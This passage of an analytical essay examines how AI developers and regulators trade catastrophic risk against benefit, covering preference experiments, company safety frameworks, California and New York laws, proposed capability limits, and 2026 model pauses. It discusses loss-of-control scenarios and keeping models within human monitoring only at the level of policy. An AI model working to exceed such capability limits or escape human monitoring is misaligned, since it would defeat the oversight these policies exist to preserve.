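A critic could say that frontiers and ceilings only hide the exchange rate. Anyone who picks B from the four options acts as if k were between 10,000 and 75,000, even if they say that nobody can weigh catastrophe against benefit.

We can do the same calculation with the policies in Gan's model. Going from full speed to the cheapest replay gives up 4.1 per cent of five years' AI services and cuts the risk by 67 percentage points. Going from there to the spare-compute replay gives up about 9 per cent more and cuts the risk by another 6 points. A regulator that chooses the cheapest replay therefore acts as if a catastrophe were as bad as losing between 6 per cent and roughly 150 per cent of those services.

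Hardly anyone would say that permanently losing control of AI is at most one and a half times as bad as losing its services for five years. The regulator may never have thought in these terms and may just have looked for the policy that lost the least service while staying under the risk ceiling. The critic is still right that the regulator should see the figure, because it shows how much risk the ceiling permits for a modest gain in services. The last choice on this frontier is also easier than it looks, because any exchange rate above 150 per cent favours the spare-compute replay, so people with very different rates could agree on it.

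### Three choices in a row

Defenders of partial orderings can reply that a board can act within a range of rates for trading risk against benefit without holding any single rate. It takes a series of choices to show which a board is doing. Suppose a company has three unrelated products and must choose between a broad release (A), a restricted release (B) and holding back (C) for each. Each product has the same risks as in the original example. The middle product also has the original benefits, the small product has a tenth of them, and the large product has ten times as much.

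| Board | Small product | Middle product | Large product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate of 15,000 | C | B | A |
| Range from 5,000 to 100,000 | B or C | A, B or C | A |
| Ceiling of 0.2% on each release | B | B | B |

All three boards may choose B for the middle product, so we can learn little from that choice about how they decided. Their choices for the other two products distinguish them. Choosing B for the small product fits only exchange rates between 1,000 and 7,500, and choosing B for the large one fits only rates between 100,000 and 750,000. These ranges don't overlap, so no single rate fits the choices of the board with a ceiling. That board has no implicit exchange rate because its rule ignores how large the benefits are.

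The board with a range of rates has some freedom with the small and middle products, but it must release the large product broadly, because no rate in its range favours anything else. An observer can therefore check whether the board's decision is consistent with its range, and the board could not defend holding back the large product by saying that its values were imprecise.

The reply to the critic succeeds, but the board with a range can still make choices that together give up benefit without reducing risk. Suppose it chooses B for the small product and C for the middle one, as its ranking permits. It gains 6 units of benefit at a total risk of 0.12 per cent. If it had held back the small product and made a restricted release of the middle one, it would have gained 60 units at the same risk.

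A ceiling on each release can be wasteful in the same way. With six small products and one large one, the ceiling leads to seven restricted releases, with a total benefit of 636 units and a total risk of about 0.7 per cent. Holding back all the small products and releasing the large one broadly would give a benefit of 1,000 units at a risk of about 0.62 per cent.

A board can avoid such losses by comparing whole programmes of releases, as with the two proposals that were better taken together. Its earlier choices then restrict its later ones. After choosing B for the middle product, it could avoid waste by keeping to rates between 10,000 and 75,000. Further choices would narrow this range until the board behaved almost as if it had a single rate. That rate would depend partly on the order in which the products arrived, and another board with the same values could end up with a different one.

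An outsider would find it even harder to infer a rate from a cap that moves. The AI Futures Project suggests tightening its monthly cap if China regulates AI in a similar way and relaxing it if China speeds up. If the US government followed this advice, a change in Chinese policy could lower the rate implied by US decisions, even though nobody in the US government had come to see a catastrophe as less bad.

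## Experiments and surveys on whether people rank and trade such outcomes

Someone who has to choose between two options will pick one, whether or not she ranks it higher. Her choice therefore doesn't show whether her rankings have gaps, which is a problem for economists as well as for outsiders studying a company's releases. To get around this, several experiments have given people another option, such as waiting, tossing a coin or answering "I don't know". The prizes were small sums of money and headphones, so the results are evidence about whether gaps exist, not about how people rank catastrophes.

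### Paying to put off a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount of money, at a small cost. According to Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, a participant could commit at once to the lottery with slightly larger prizes, commit at once to a slightly larger sum, or keep both original options open and choose a week later. Someone who considers the original lottery and sum exactly equal should commit, because either improved option is better than anything she can get by waiting. A person who waits anyway therefore seems to have incomplete preferences, which makes the experiment a practical version of the small-improvement argument.

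Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. *Are preferences incomplete?* reports a similar, earlier experiment in which two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory had at least some gaps in their preferences.

The design separates gaps in a ranking from ties quite well, but people may also pay to wait because they expect to know more next week about what they need. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the result shows indecision only if we assume that gaps are linked to a wish to keep options open. Similarly, a company that delays a release at some cost could have a complete ranking and be waiting for test results.

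Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested deferral with headsets that had similar prices but different features. Their two experiments included 282 people, who saw every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from each menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one person in four won the headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who changed an earlier choice paid more.

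About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the menus. In the first experiment, they knew they could try the headsets before the final choice, so they may have been paying for information. The second experiment removed that opportunity and people deferred about as often, which suggests that information was not the main reason. But the fee was half as large in the second experiment, which may also have affected how often people deferred.

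A stronger reason for doubt is that 58 people in the first experiment deferred at least once when the menu contained only one headset. They had nothing to compare, and deferring could only cost them money. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis and accept that deferral alone cannot show a gap in someone's ranking.

### Leaving the choice to a coin

Cettolin and Riedl asked people to bet on one of two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. People knew the contents of the first urn, which changed over 21 questions from all red to all black in steps of five balls. They didn't know the contents of the second urn, which stayed the same. A ball of the right colour won €15. On each question, people could also let a fair random device choose the urn for them.

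Suppose someone wins if she draws a red ball, and she thinks the unknown urn gives her a 42 per cent chance. She should choose the first urn when it has 45 red balls and the unknown urn when the first has 40. With a single estimate, she would be indifferent on at most one question. But if she has a range of estimates, as in Bewley's theory, say from 33 to 47 per cent, she cannot rank the urns when the first has 35, 40 or 45 red balls, and she may use the random device all three times.

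Of the 55 participants, Cettolin and Riedl analysed the 35 who had made no plainly bad choice on the first or last question. About 48 per cent of these used the device at least twice, usually on neighbouring questions. The option was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", so some people may have meant only that the urns were close enough not to matter. To check this, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50 for a new group. People who treated near-ties as ties should have used the device repeatedly here too, but 90 per cent used it once or never. In a third experiment, the unknown urn carried a larger prize, and use of the device shifted towards questions where the known urn was better, as expected if people hold a range of estimates.

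People might also like the coin toss for its own sake, for example because it makes them less dependent on the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, the published version of the work, therefore added an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Among participants who had repeatedly chosen the coin toss, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. The clear cases of incomplete preferences are thus closer to a quarter of all participants than to a half.

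### Saying "I don't know"

The most direct way to find out whether people can rank two outcomes is to ask them. For *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online and had them compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

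To give people a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from their answers and paid some participants according to what they would probably have chosen in a comparison they never saw. The estimate excluded "don't know" answers, so a person who was unsure could say so and keep a doubtful answer from distorting her payment.

Thirty-nine per cent said "don't know" at least once, but that was the answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. People distinguished gaps from ties. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and less than 1 per cent said they did not know. They also tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between very different ones, as we would expect from Chang's account of hard choices.

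The method is much worse at distinguishing a gap from missing information or hard arithmetic. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 other people comparisons in which letters stood for unknown amounts between $0 and $20. Each pair listed the payment if the word was not a verb, then the payment if it was.

| Comparison | Ranked one higher | Tie | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, $x) and ($14, $x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
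| ($14, $x) and ($8, $x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, $x) and ($14, $y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Payments given as long formulas, first pair | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Payments given as long formulas, second pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

Nielsen and Rigotti take these figures as a sign that people use the "don't know" answer properly. The figures do show that people choose it when they don't know, but someone who gives up on a formula may still have a complete ranking of the sums of money it stands for. In Sen's terms, "don't know" can reflect either tentative or assertive incompleteness.

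The main experiment partly avoids this problem, because its gambles were simple and people reported how sure they were about the chance of a verb. Of those who were unsure, 43 per cent reported at least one gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new groups the exact probability, 37 per cent still reported gaps. They conclude that most gaps come from people's tastes, here their attitudes to risk, rather than their beliefs.

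That is hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's results, in which repeated use of the random device almost disappeared without the unknown urn. But the two experiments differ in many ways. Comparing a gamble with a fixed sum may be easier than comparing two gambles, and "don't know" is a different answer from "I am indifferent". The disagreement still matters for a board, because more testing can close a gap in beliefs but not one in tastes.

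### What happens when people have to choose

Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people compare the same pairs without the options of a tie or "don't know", with the two rounds in random order. When people stated a clear preference in the round that allowed those answers, they chose the other gamble 14 per cent of the time in the round that didn't. Ninety-five per cent of participants reversed themselves in this way at least once, so if every reversal reveals a gap in a person's ranking, hardly anyone has a complete ranking.

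Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that researchers often interpret changing choices as evidence against stable, complete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues' proof about forced choices shows how an incomplete ranking could produce such changes, but so could a mistake or a change of mind. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that the pairs with the most reversals were also those that other people most often said they could not rank. This suggests that incomplete preferences contribute to the reversals, though both patterns would also appear if people had a preference but found it hard to work out.

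In the headset experiments, 71 per cent of the people who could defer were fully consistent in the choices they made, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. But people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. The correction changed the figures to 61 and 57 per cent, reducing the difference from 14 percentage points to 4.

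The difference was clearer among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. Of these, 47 per cent were consistent when they had to choose, compared with 78 per cent when they could defer. For people who called themselves decisive, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. Forced choice seems to reduce consistency most among people who find choosing difficult.

The experiments make it likely that some people have real gaps in their rankings, even in simple choices about money. Estimates of how common the gaps are depend heavily on the method, ranging from gaps in 3 per cent of comparisons to gaps in nearly everyone's rankings. Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices reflect people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments, because reported gaps are so rare. They expect more gaps in complicated decisions, and releasing an AI system broadly differs from holding it back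 far more than two bets on a dictionary differ from each other.

### Losses that people refuse to price

Psychologists have also studied whether people will trade some losses at all. In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca coined the term "protected values" for values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. They found that people with such values often cared little about quantity, so someone with a protected value about natural forests might think destroying a small forest is as wrong as destroying a large one.

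Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with human survival at all may see no difference between the restricted release B and the riskier broad release A, so their view may not help a board choose between them. This view differs slightly from strict priority, which would always rank B above A.

Protected values are also less firm than they sound. In later work, Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of cases where their rule might have to give way, or described the harm as very small and very unlikely. Many people then accepted trades they had said they would never make. As with forced choices, the answers alone don't show whether people had an exchange rate all along and disliked admitting it, or yielded to the pressure of the question.

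Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people judge others who make such trades. In one experiment, a hospital administrator had to choose between spending a million dollars to save a boy's life and keeping the money for the hospital's other needs. People condemned him for keeping the money. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy only after deliberating for a long time. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

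The same choice can often be described as either a taboo or a tragic trade-off. Some opponents of a market in human organs softened when Tetlock's team asked them to suppose that the market was the only way to save certain lives and that poor people would be protected. Carlsmith's list of reasons for deploying an AI system includes both profit and cures for diseases, so a question could present the risk of extinction as a taboo trade-off against profit or a tragic one against cures. People could well accept more risk when the question mentions cures, even if the deployment were identical.

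### What chance of an AI catastrophe people would accept

Few surveys ask people how large a chance of AI catastrophe they would accept, and for what benefit. Surveys more often ask what people expect. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, for example, draws on a question asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. About a quarter of Americans named AI or something similar. This measures awareness of the risk but not willingness to accept it, since someone who named AI might want it banned or think the risk well worth taking.

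Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) claims that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a journalist's judgement, not a survey result, and it probably holds for healthy people with safer alternatives. Patients with a fatal disease accept riskier operations, and Bostrom prefers this comparison.

There is no reliable figure for the share of people who would answer "none", or for how it compares with the share who would name a number. Such figures would also be hard to interpret. A "none" could express strict priority, disgust at a taboo trade-off or anger about who gets the profits, and some people with no settled view would name a number because they felt obliged to answer. A useful survey would offer "I don't know" as a separate answer, ask about profits and cures separately, and repeat the question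 with a slightly larger benefit to distinguish people who consider the outcomes equally good from people who cannot rank them.

Aumann objected that completeness describes real people inaccurately and that it is hard to accept even as an ideal. Experiments and surveys can support only the first objection. Even if everyone's rankings had gaps, society might have good reason to settle on one rate for trading one outcome against another. If everyone did name a rate, their answers might still rest on a misunderstanding of the risk. People's answers would matter more directly to Häggström's proposal, which makes their agreement a condition for building superintelligence, though somebody would still have to decide whether "I don't know" counts as a refusal.

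## Company frameworks and laws: how written rules set risk against benefit

A few company officials decide whether to release an AI system, and most of the people affected have no say. Since 2023, several of the largest developers have published rules for these decisions, and governments have started to require such rules. The rules rarely specify a maximum probability of catastrophe or how much benefit would justify a given risk. Even so, their wording often determines whether any benefit can justify a catastrophic risk.

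### Thresholds for what a model can do

Companies can test a model's abilities much more easily than they can estimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Most frameworks therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To set a threshold, Google identifies the main routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds lower thresholds in some of these areas to catch significant risks that may appear sooner.

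Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its rules, starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small, low-skilled group learning to carry out complex biological work. Before counting any safeguards, it then assigns the model to one of three levels.

| Level | When a model reaches it | Condition for release | Condition for further development |
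|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or releasing it would make one possible and nothing can reduce that risk | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | None at this level |
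| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | None for catastrophic risk, though other factors may count | None |

Under Meta's framework, one scenario is enough to put a model in a higher risk level, so Meta does not need to rank a pandemic against a loss of control. A board with an incomplete ranking of catastrophes might be unable to make that comparison.

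### Where benefits may count

Under Meta's 2025 framework, development had to stop at a critical risk that nobody could reduce, and benefits were weighed below that level. Under the second version, development at the critical level must still stop if the safeguards are not good enough, although the level's label, "Develop with Mitigations", sounds more permissive. At the start of a project, Meta records a model's expected benefits, expected abilities and planned uses to find comparable models. The conditions in the table do not include benefits.

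This rule is a ceiling on risk. Suppose A, the broad release, leaves the model at the high risk level, while the safeguards in B, the restricted release, reduce its risk to moderate. Meta would have to choose B or hold the model back, even if A's benefit rose from 100 units to a million. If several options are at the moderate level, the company may choose among them on other grounds, including profit.

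For a model at the critical level, Meta promises to prevent theft and tampering as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Cost can therefore limit how well the company protects its most dangerous models, even though profit cannot justify releasing them.

The ceiling also covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, currently impossible to bring about without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta handles harms that unfold gradually, or that people could partly repair, through other processes. The ceiling might never cover a slow loss of human influence over the economy, even though such a loss could end as badly as a sudden loss of control.

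Google's rules leave more room for weighing. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches no threshold. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, safeguards must reduce the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" before external release. Google gives no figure for that level, but lists considerations such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often similar harm has happened before.

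Google also has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. It can meet this requirement by reaching a recommended level of security or by judging that its security is adequate for another reason. The framework also explicitly lets Google decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. That decision replaces only the security requirement, so the condition on safeguards still applies.

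Benefits also influence that condition, though less directly. Google wants each safeguard to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". An official who supported the broad release could argue that stricter safeguards would be disproportionate, and a larger benefit would presumably strengthen that argument. Because Google states no exchange rate, two officials could apply the same rules to the same facts and choose differently, like members of a board whose rates range from 5,000 to 100,000.

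The two companies also differ on continued development. If a Google model reaches a misuse threshold, the company can keep developing it without the safeguards it would need for release, as long as the weights are secure enough. For a model that reaches a threshold in AI research, Google also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use. Meta's critical level applies to development itself. Meta thinks a loss of control is about as likely with internal use as with public release, so keeping a model internal would not remove this risk.

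Some benefits are easier to weigh against a harm because they are of the same kind. A model that finds flaws in software can help people attack a system or repair it. Meta plans to compare the effects on attackers and defenders, and to consider giving defenders special access. If Meta finds that a restricted release prevents more serious attacks than it causes, it can prefer that release without assigning a value to catastrophe.

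### Rules that depend on competitors

A company's choice can also depend on what its competitors do. Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. If they do, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar provision. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework requires safeguards before release for systems with "High" capability, and also during development for systems with "Critical" capability.

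Since version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has applied this reasoning to scaling by making a pause depend on the company's lead over its rivals. A company far ahead can pause without being overtaken, but if a less careful competitor is close behind, a pause may only change which company builds the dangerous model first.

A conditional pause rule is consistent with either a ceiling or a single exchange rate, because a pause that prevents less risk is a worse option under both. But the condition changes what the company promises. An outsider needs to know only how dangerous the model is to apply an unconditional rule, but must also judge how far ahead the company is and what its rivals would do to apply a conditional one. The company usually has better information about both.

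### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Someone who cares about consequences has good reason to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. If the world would be almost as dangerous without the release, withholding the model prevents little harm and may deprive patients or businesses of something useful.

The figure depends on the baseline, however. In this invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1 per cent with no general-purpose AI, is 1.5 per cent with the models already available, and rises to 1.6 per cent after the release.

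| Baseline | Chance before the release | Chance after it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general-purpose AI | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| Models already available | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.1 points |

If two companies both refuse any release that adds more than 0.2 points, the one using the first baseline will hold this model back and the one using the second will release it. Both could truthfully report that they had followed the same limit. An outsider who compared only their published decisions could not tell which company was more careful.

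Meta and Google use different baselines in some of their risk assessments. Meta defines several of its cyber scenarios by how much cheaper or faster an attack becomes than it would be without advanced AI. It also studies comparable models, but a competitor's release does not change that baseline. The baseline for Google's comparison with other public models rises whenever someone releases a more capable model or one with weaker safeguards.

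A rising baseline can hide growth in the total risk. If ten companies in turn each add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent without any of them breaking the limit.

Fixing the baseline also has a drawback. In the example, the models already available exceed the limit by themselves, so a company using the first baseline could never release a model of similar ability, even one that added no risk. One solution would be to publish both figures, since the rising baseline shows what a single refusal would achieve and the fixed one shows how much risk all the releases have created together.

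A company that counts only the risk a new model adds should also count only the benefit it adds. If similar models are already available, a new one adds little risk, but it probably adds little benefit as well, since most customers could use a rival's product. Comparing the added risk with the total benefit would make almost any release look worthwhile.

Another difficulty is that competitors respond to one another. Two companies may each plan a release assuming the other will go ahead. Each is right that its own release adds little risk, but the world would be much safer if both held back. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it calls the safety and security of advanced models a global public good and notes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

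### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security commit to defining tiers of risk in advance. They must judge the risks acceptable before proceeding with development or release, but they propose the criteria themselves, much as Google and Meta already do.

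California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds only determine which incidents a company has to plan for, and they don't imply that 51 deaths are as bad as a billion dollars in damage. The law sets no maximum probability for these incidents.

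A developer can therefore break the California law by departing from its own framework. This gives companies a reason to write vague rules, because the law helps enforce a risk ceiling if the framework contains one, but enforces very little beyond the procedure if the framework permits weighing risk against benefit.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and use another. A company could also have a more innocent reason, such as wanting to promise more in public than it is willing to make legally binding. In either case, the legal document may not show how the company makes its decisions.

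New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act in December 2025 brought it closer to California's approach. Courts often decide what is reasonable by comparing the danger with the burden of avoiding it, so a ban on "unreasonable" risk can look like a fixed limit while leaving a judge to weigh the two.

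### Whether to set a number

A government could avoid this vagueness by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's example of 1 per cent a month for each company is one such limit, and aviation rules set much stricter ones. A number would let outsiders compare companies and add up their risks. It would also separate how much risk society will accept, which the public should debate, from how risky a model is, which specialists should judge. A company that decides what is "acceptable" currently answers both questions.

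The usual reply is that nobody can estimate the probability well enough. Google concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing. To see how large the uncertainty can be, suppose the chance of an AI-assisted attack depends on three factors, with these invented ranges:

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts in a year | 1 | 10 |
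| Chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the model's help then leads to a catastrophe | 0.01% | 1% |

Multiplying the low estimates gives a yearly risk of 0.001 per cent, and the high ones give about 5 per cent. A ceiling of 0.2 per cent falls between the two. If further tests showed that attackers got past the safeguards exactly 10 per cent of the time, the high figure would still be about 1 per cent, because the tests would not change the estimates for the other two factors, which depend on people and laboratories outside the company.

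Tests can support fairly precise claims about safeguards. After 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, a company can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But attackers do not choose their methods at random from the company's test set, and nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe by repeated trials.

Companies do use numbers for test results. Meta considers a model no more than a moderate cyber risk if it scores below 75 per cent in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each challenge. Allowing ten tries makes the test quite sensitive, because a model that solves a challenge on 13 per cent of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten about 75 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. If a model reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta runs harder tests and treats the model as high risk until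 they are finished.

Meta also gives an example criterion for biological risk: a model must refuse or answer safely in at least 80 per cent of cases on one benchmark, and in at least 40 per cent under attack. These limits are easy to check, but they measure the model's behaviour on a test. Converting an 80 per cent score into a chance of catastrophe would require something like the other rows of the table.

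Probabilities are hard to estimate under verbal rules too. An official who calls a risk "acceptable" has the same poor evidence as one who calls it 0.1 per cent, and critics can dispute the second claim more easily. A numerical rule could also allow for uncertainty by specifying which estimate must be below the limit. If it is the high estimate, the company in the example cannot release its model until it learns more. If a middle estimate is enough, the result depends on how the company averages figures that differ by a factor of 5,000. That choice probably matters more than whether the limit is 0.1 or 0.2 per cent.

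Meta takes the more cautious approach in one case, when a release would introduce a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity it cannot bound. Such a risk can be enough to place the model at the critical level. A company that weighed benefits against its best guess of the risk might ignore that risk for lack of evidence.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on what models can do, rather than on the probability of catastrophe. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI.

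*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), an article in The Vanguard USA, gives several of Pachocki's log-perplexity figures. If these are natural logarithms, we can calculate the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word).

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
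| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 0.08, the same as the fall from 0.76 to 0.68, but nothing suggests that the two steps add equal danger. Perplexity can at best rank models, like the ordinal numbers discussed earlier, so a developer can use it to decide where to stop but not to estimate how much risk one more step would add.

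Perplexity does not even rank models reliably by capability. According to The Vanguard USA, Pachocki acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without any fall in perplexity, and that developers use different data. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because the company measured them on its own internal code. The proposal also leaves open what improvement in monitoring would be enough and who would confirm it, International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

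Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* turned the idea into two principles. Developers should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and they should show that their safeguards are sufficient before they cross each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold should be about whether people can monitor the models. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

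The first principle applies even to an AI whose aims perfectly match its makers', because OpenAI thinks a system far beyond human understanding might still be beyond human control. Better evidence that the AI is well-intentioned would not be enough to remove the limit. Under the second principle, a developer without sufficient safeguards has to wait, even if its next model might cure many diseases. OpenAI continues building AI for its benefits, but does not treat those benefits as evidence that a model may cross a threshold.

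OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This compares two outcomes without mentioning probability, so it does not establish strict priority. A board with an exchange rate of 15,000 would also prefer holding back to a certain catastrophe, yet it would still rank the broad release A above holding back. How large a chance of losing control OpenAI would accept depends on what counts as a sufficient safeguard, and OpenAI expects that deciding this will require some judgement.

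### Waiting periods and the power to block a model

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, described the trade-off more openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as OpenAI's two principles, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, though never zero.

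If he is right, comparing release of a model with holding it back leaves out the most important options, which are ways to make the same release less risky. Some risk will still remain, and somebody will have to decide whether to accept it.

Amodei proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before a commercial release.
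2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block one that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company waits, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. The government can block the training or use of a model that reaches certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

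The fifth principle resembles OpenAI's second but has a government enforce it. Infocom points out that OpenAI left the role of governments open. Amodei does not propose a separate limit on how far AI may exceed people.

The waiting period is unusual because it applies to every much more capable model, even one that has passed all its tests. A delay with no other effect would turn A into A-minus. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the justification is that human researchers would use the time to study the new model. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research if it has found internal use to be safe.

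In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that such a wait, if it lasted 60 to 90 days, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He expects a 14-day wait to delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer.

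Lifland is less convinced by rules that tie progress to proof of safety at each threshold. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which a regulator could apply without deciding whether a particular model is safe. He accepts that the government should be able to block models. He thinks disputes over its judgements are unavoidable, but that this is still better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

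Amodei's proposals would also leave some weighing to the courts. He wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every safety rule. The government would apply something like a ceiling on risk before a release, and if something went wrong afterward, judges would compare the burden of further precautions with the harm.

Amodei opposes a general pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These reasons have different implications for how he ranks the outcomes. Thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. The first reason would not apply in that case. If Amodei still opposed the pause,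 he would be judging the benefits of going ahead worth whatever risk remains. If he supported it, his present position would rest mainly on what competitors might do.

Some members of Congress do not think these benefits should count. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. This comes close to giving risk strict priority over benefit, but only for systems that powerful, and officials would need a way to recognise such a system before a company built one.

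## Release and pause decisions of 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or withheld a model that they could have released, or put off training the next one. These decisions seem to have lost them money or part of their lead, but they are weak evidence of how the companies rank benefit against catastrophe. Most of the decisions fit a single exchange rate between the two, a range of rates, and a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe about equally well.

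### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Axios called this possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

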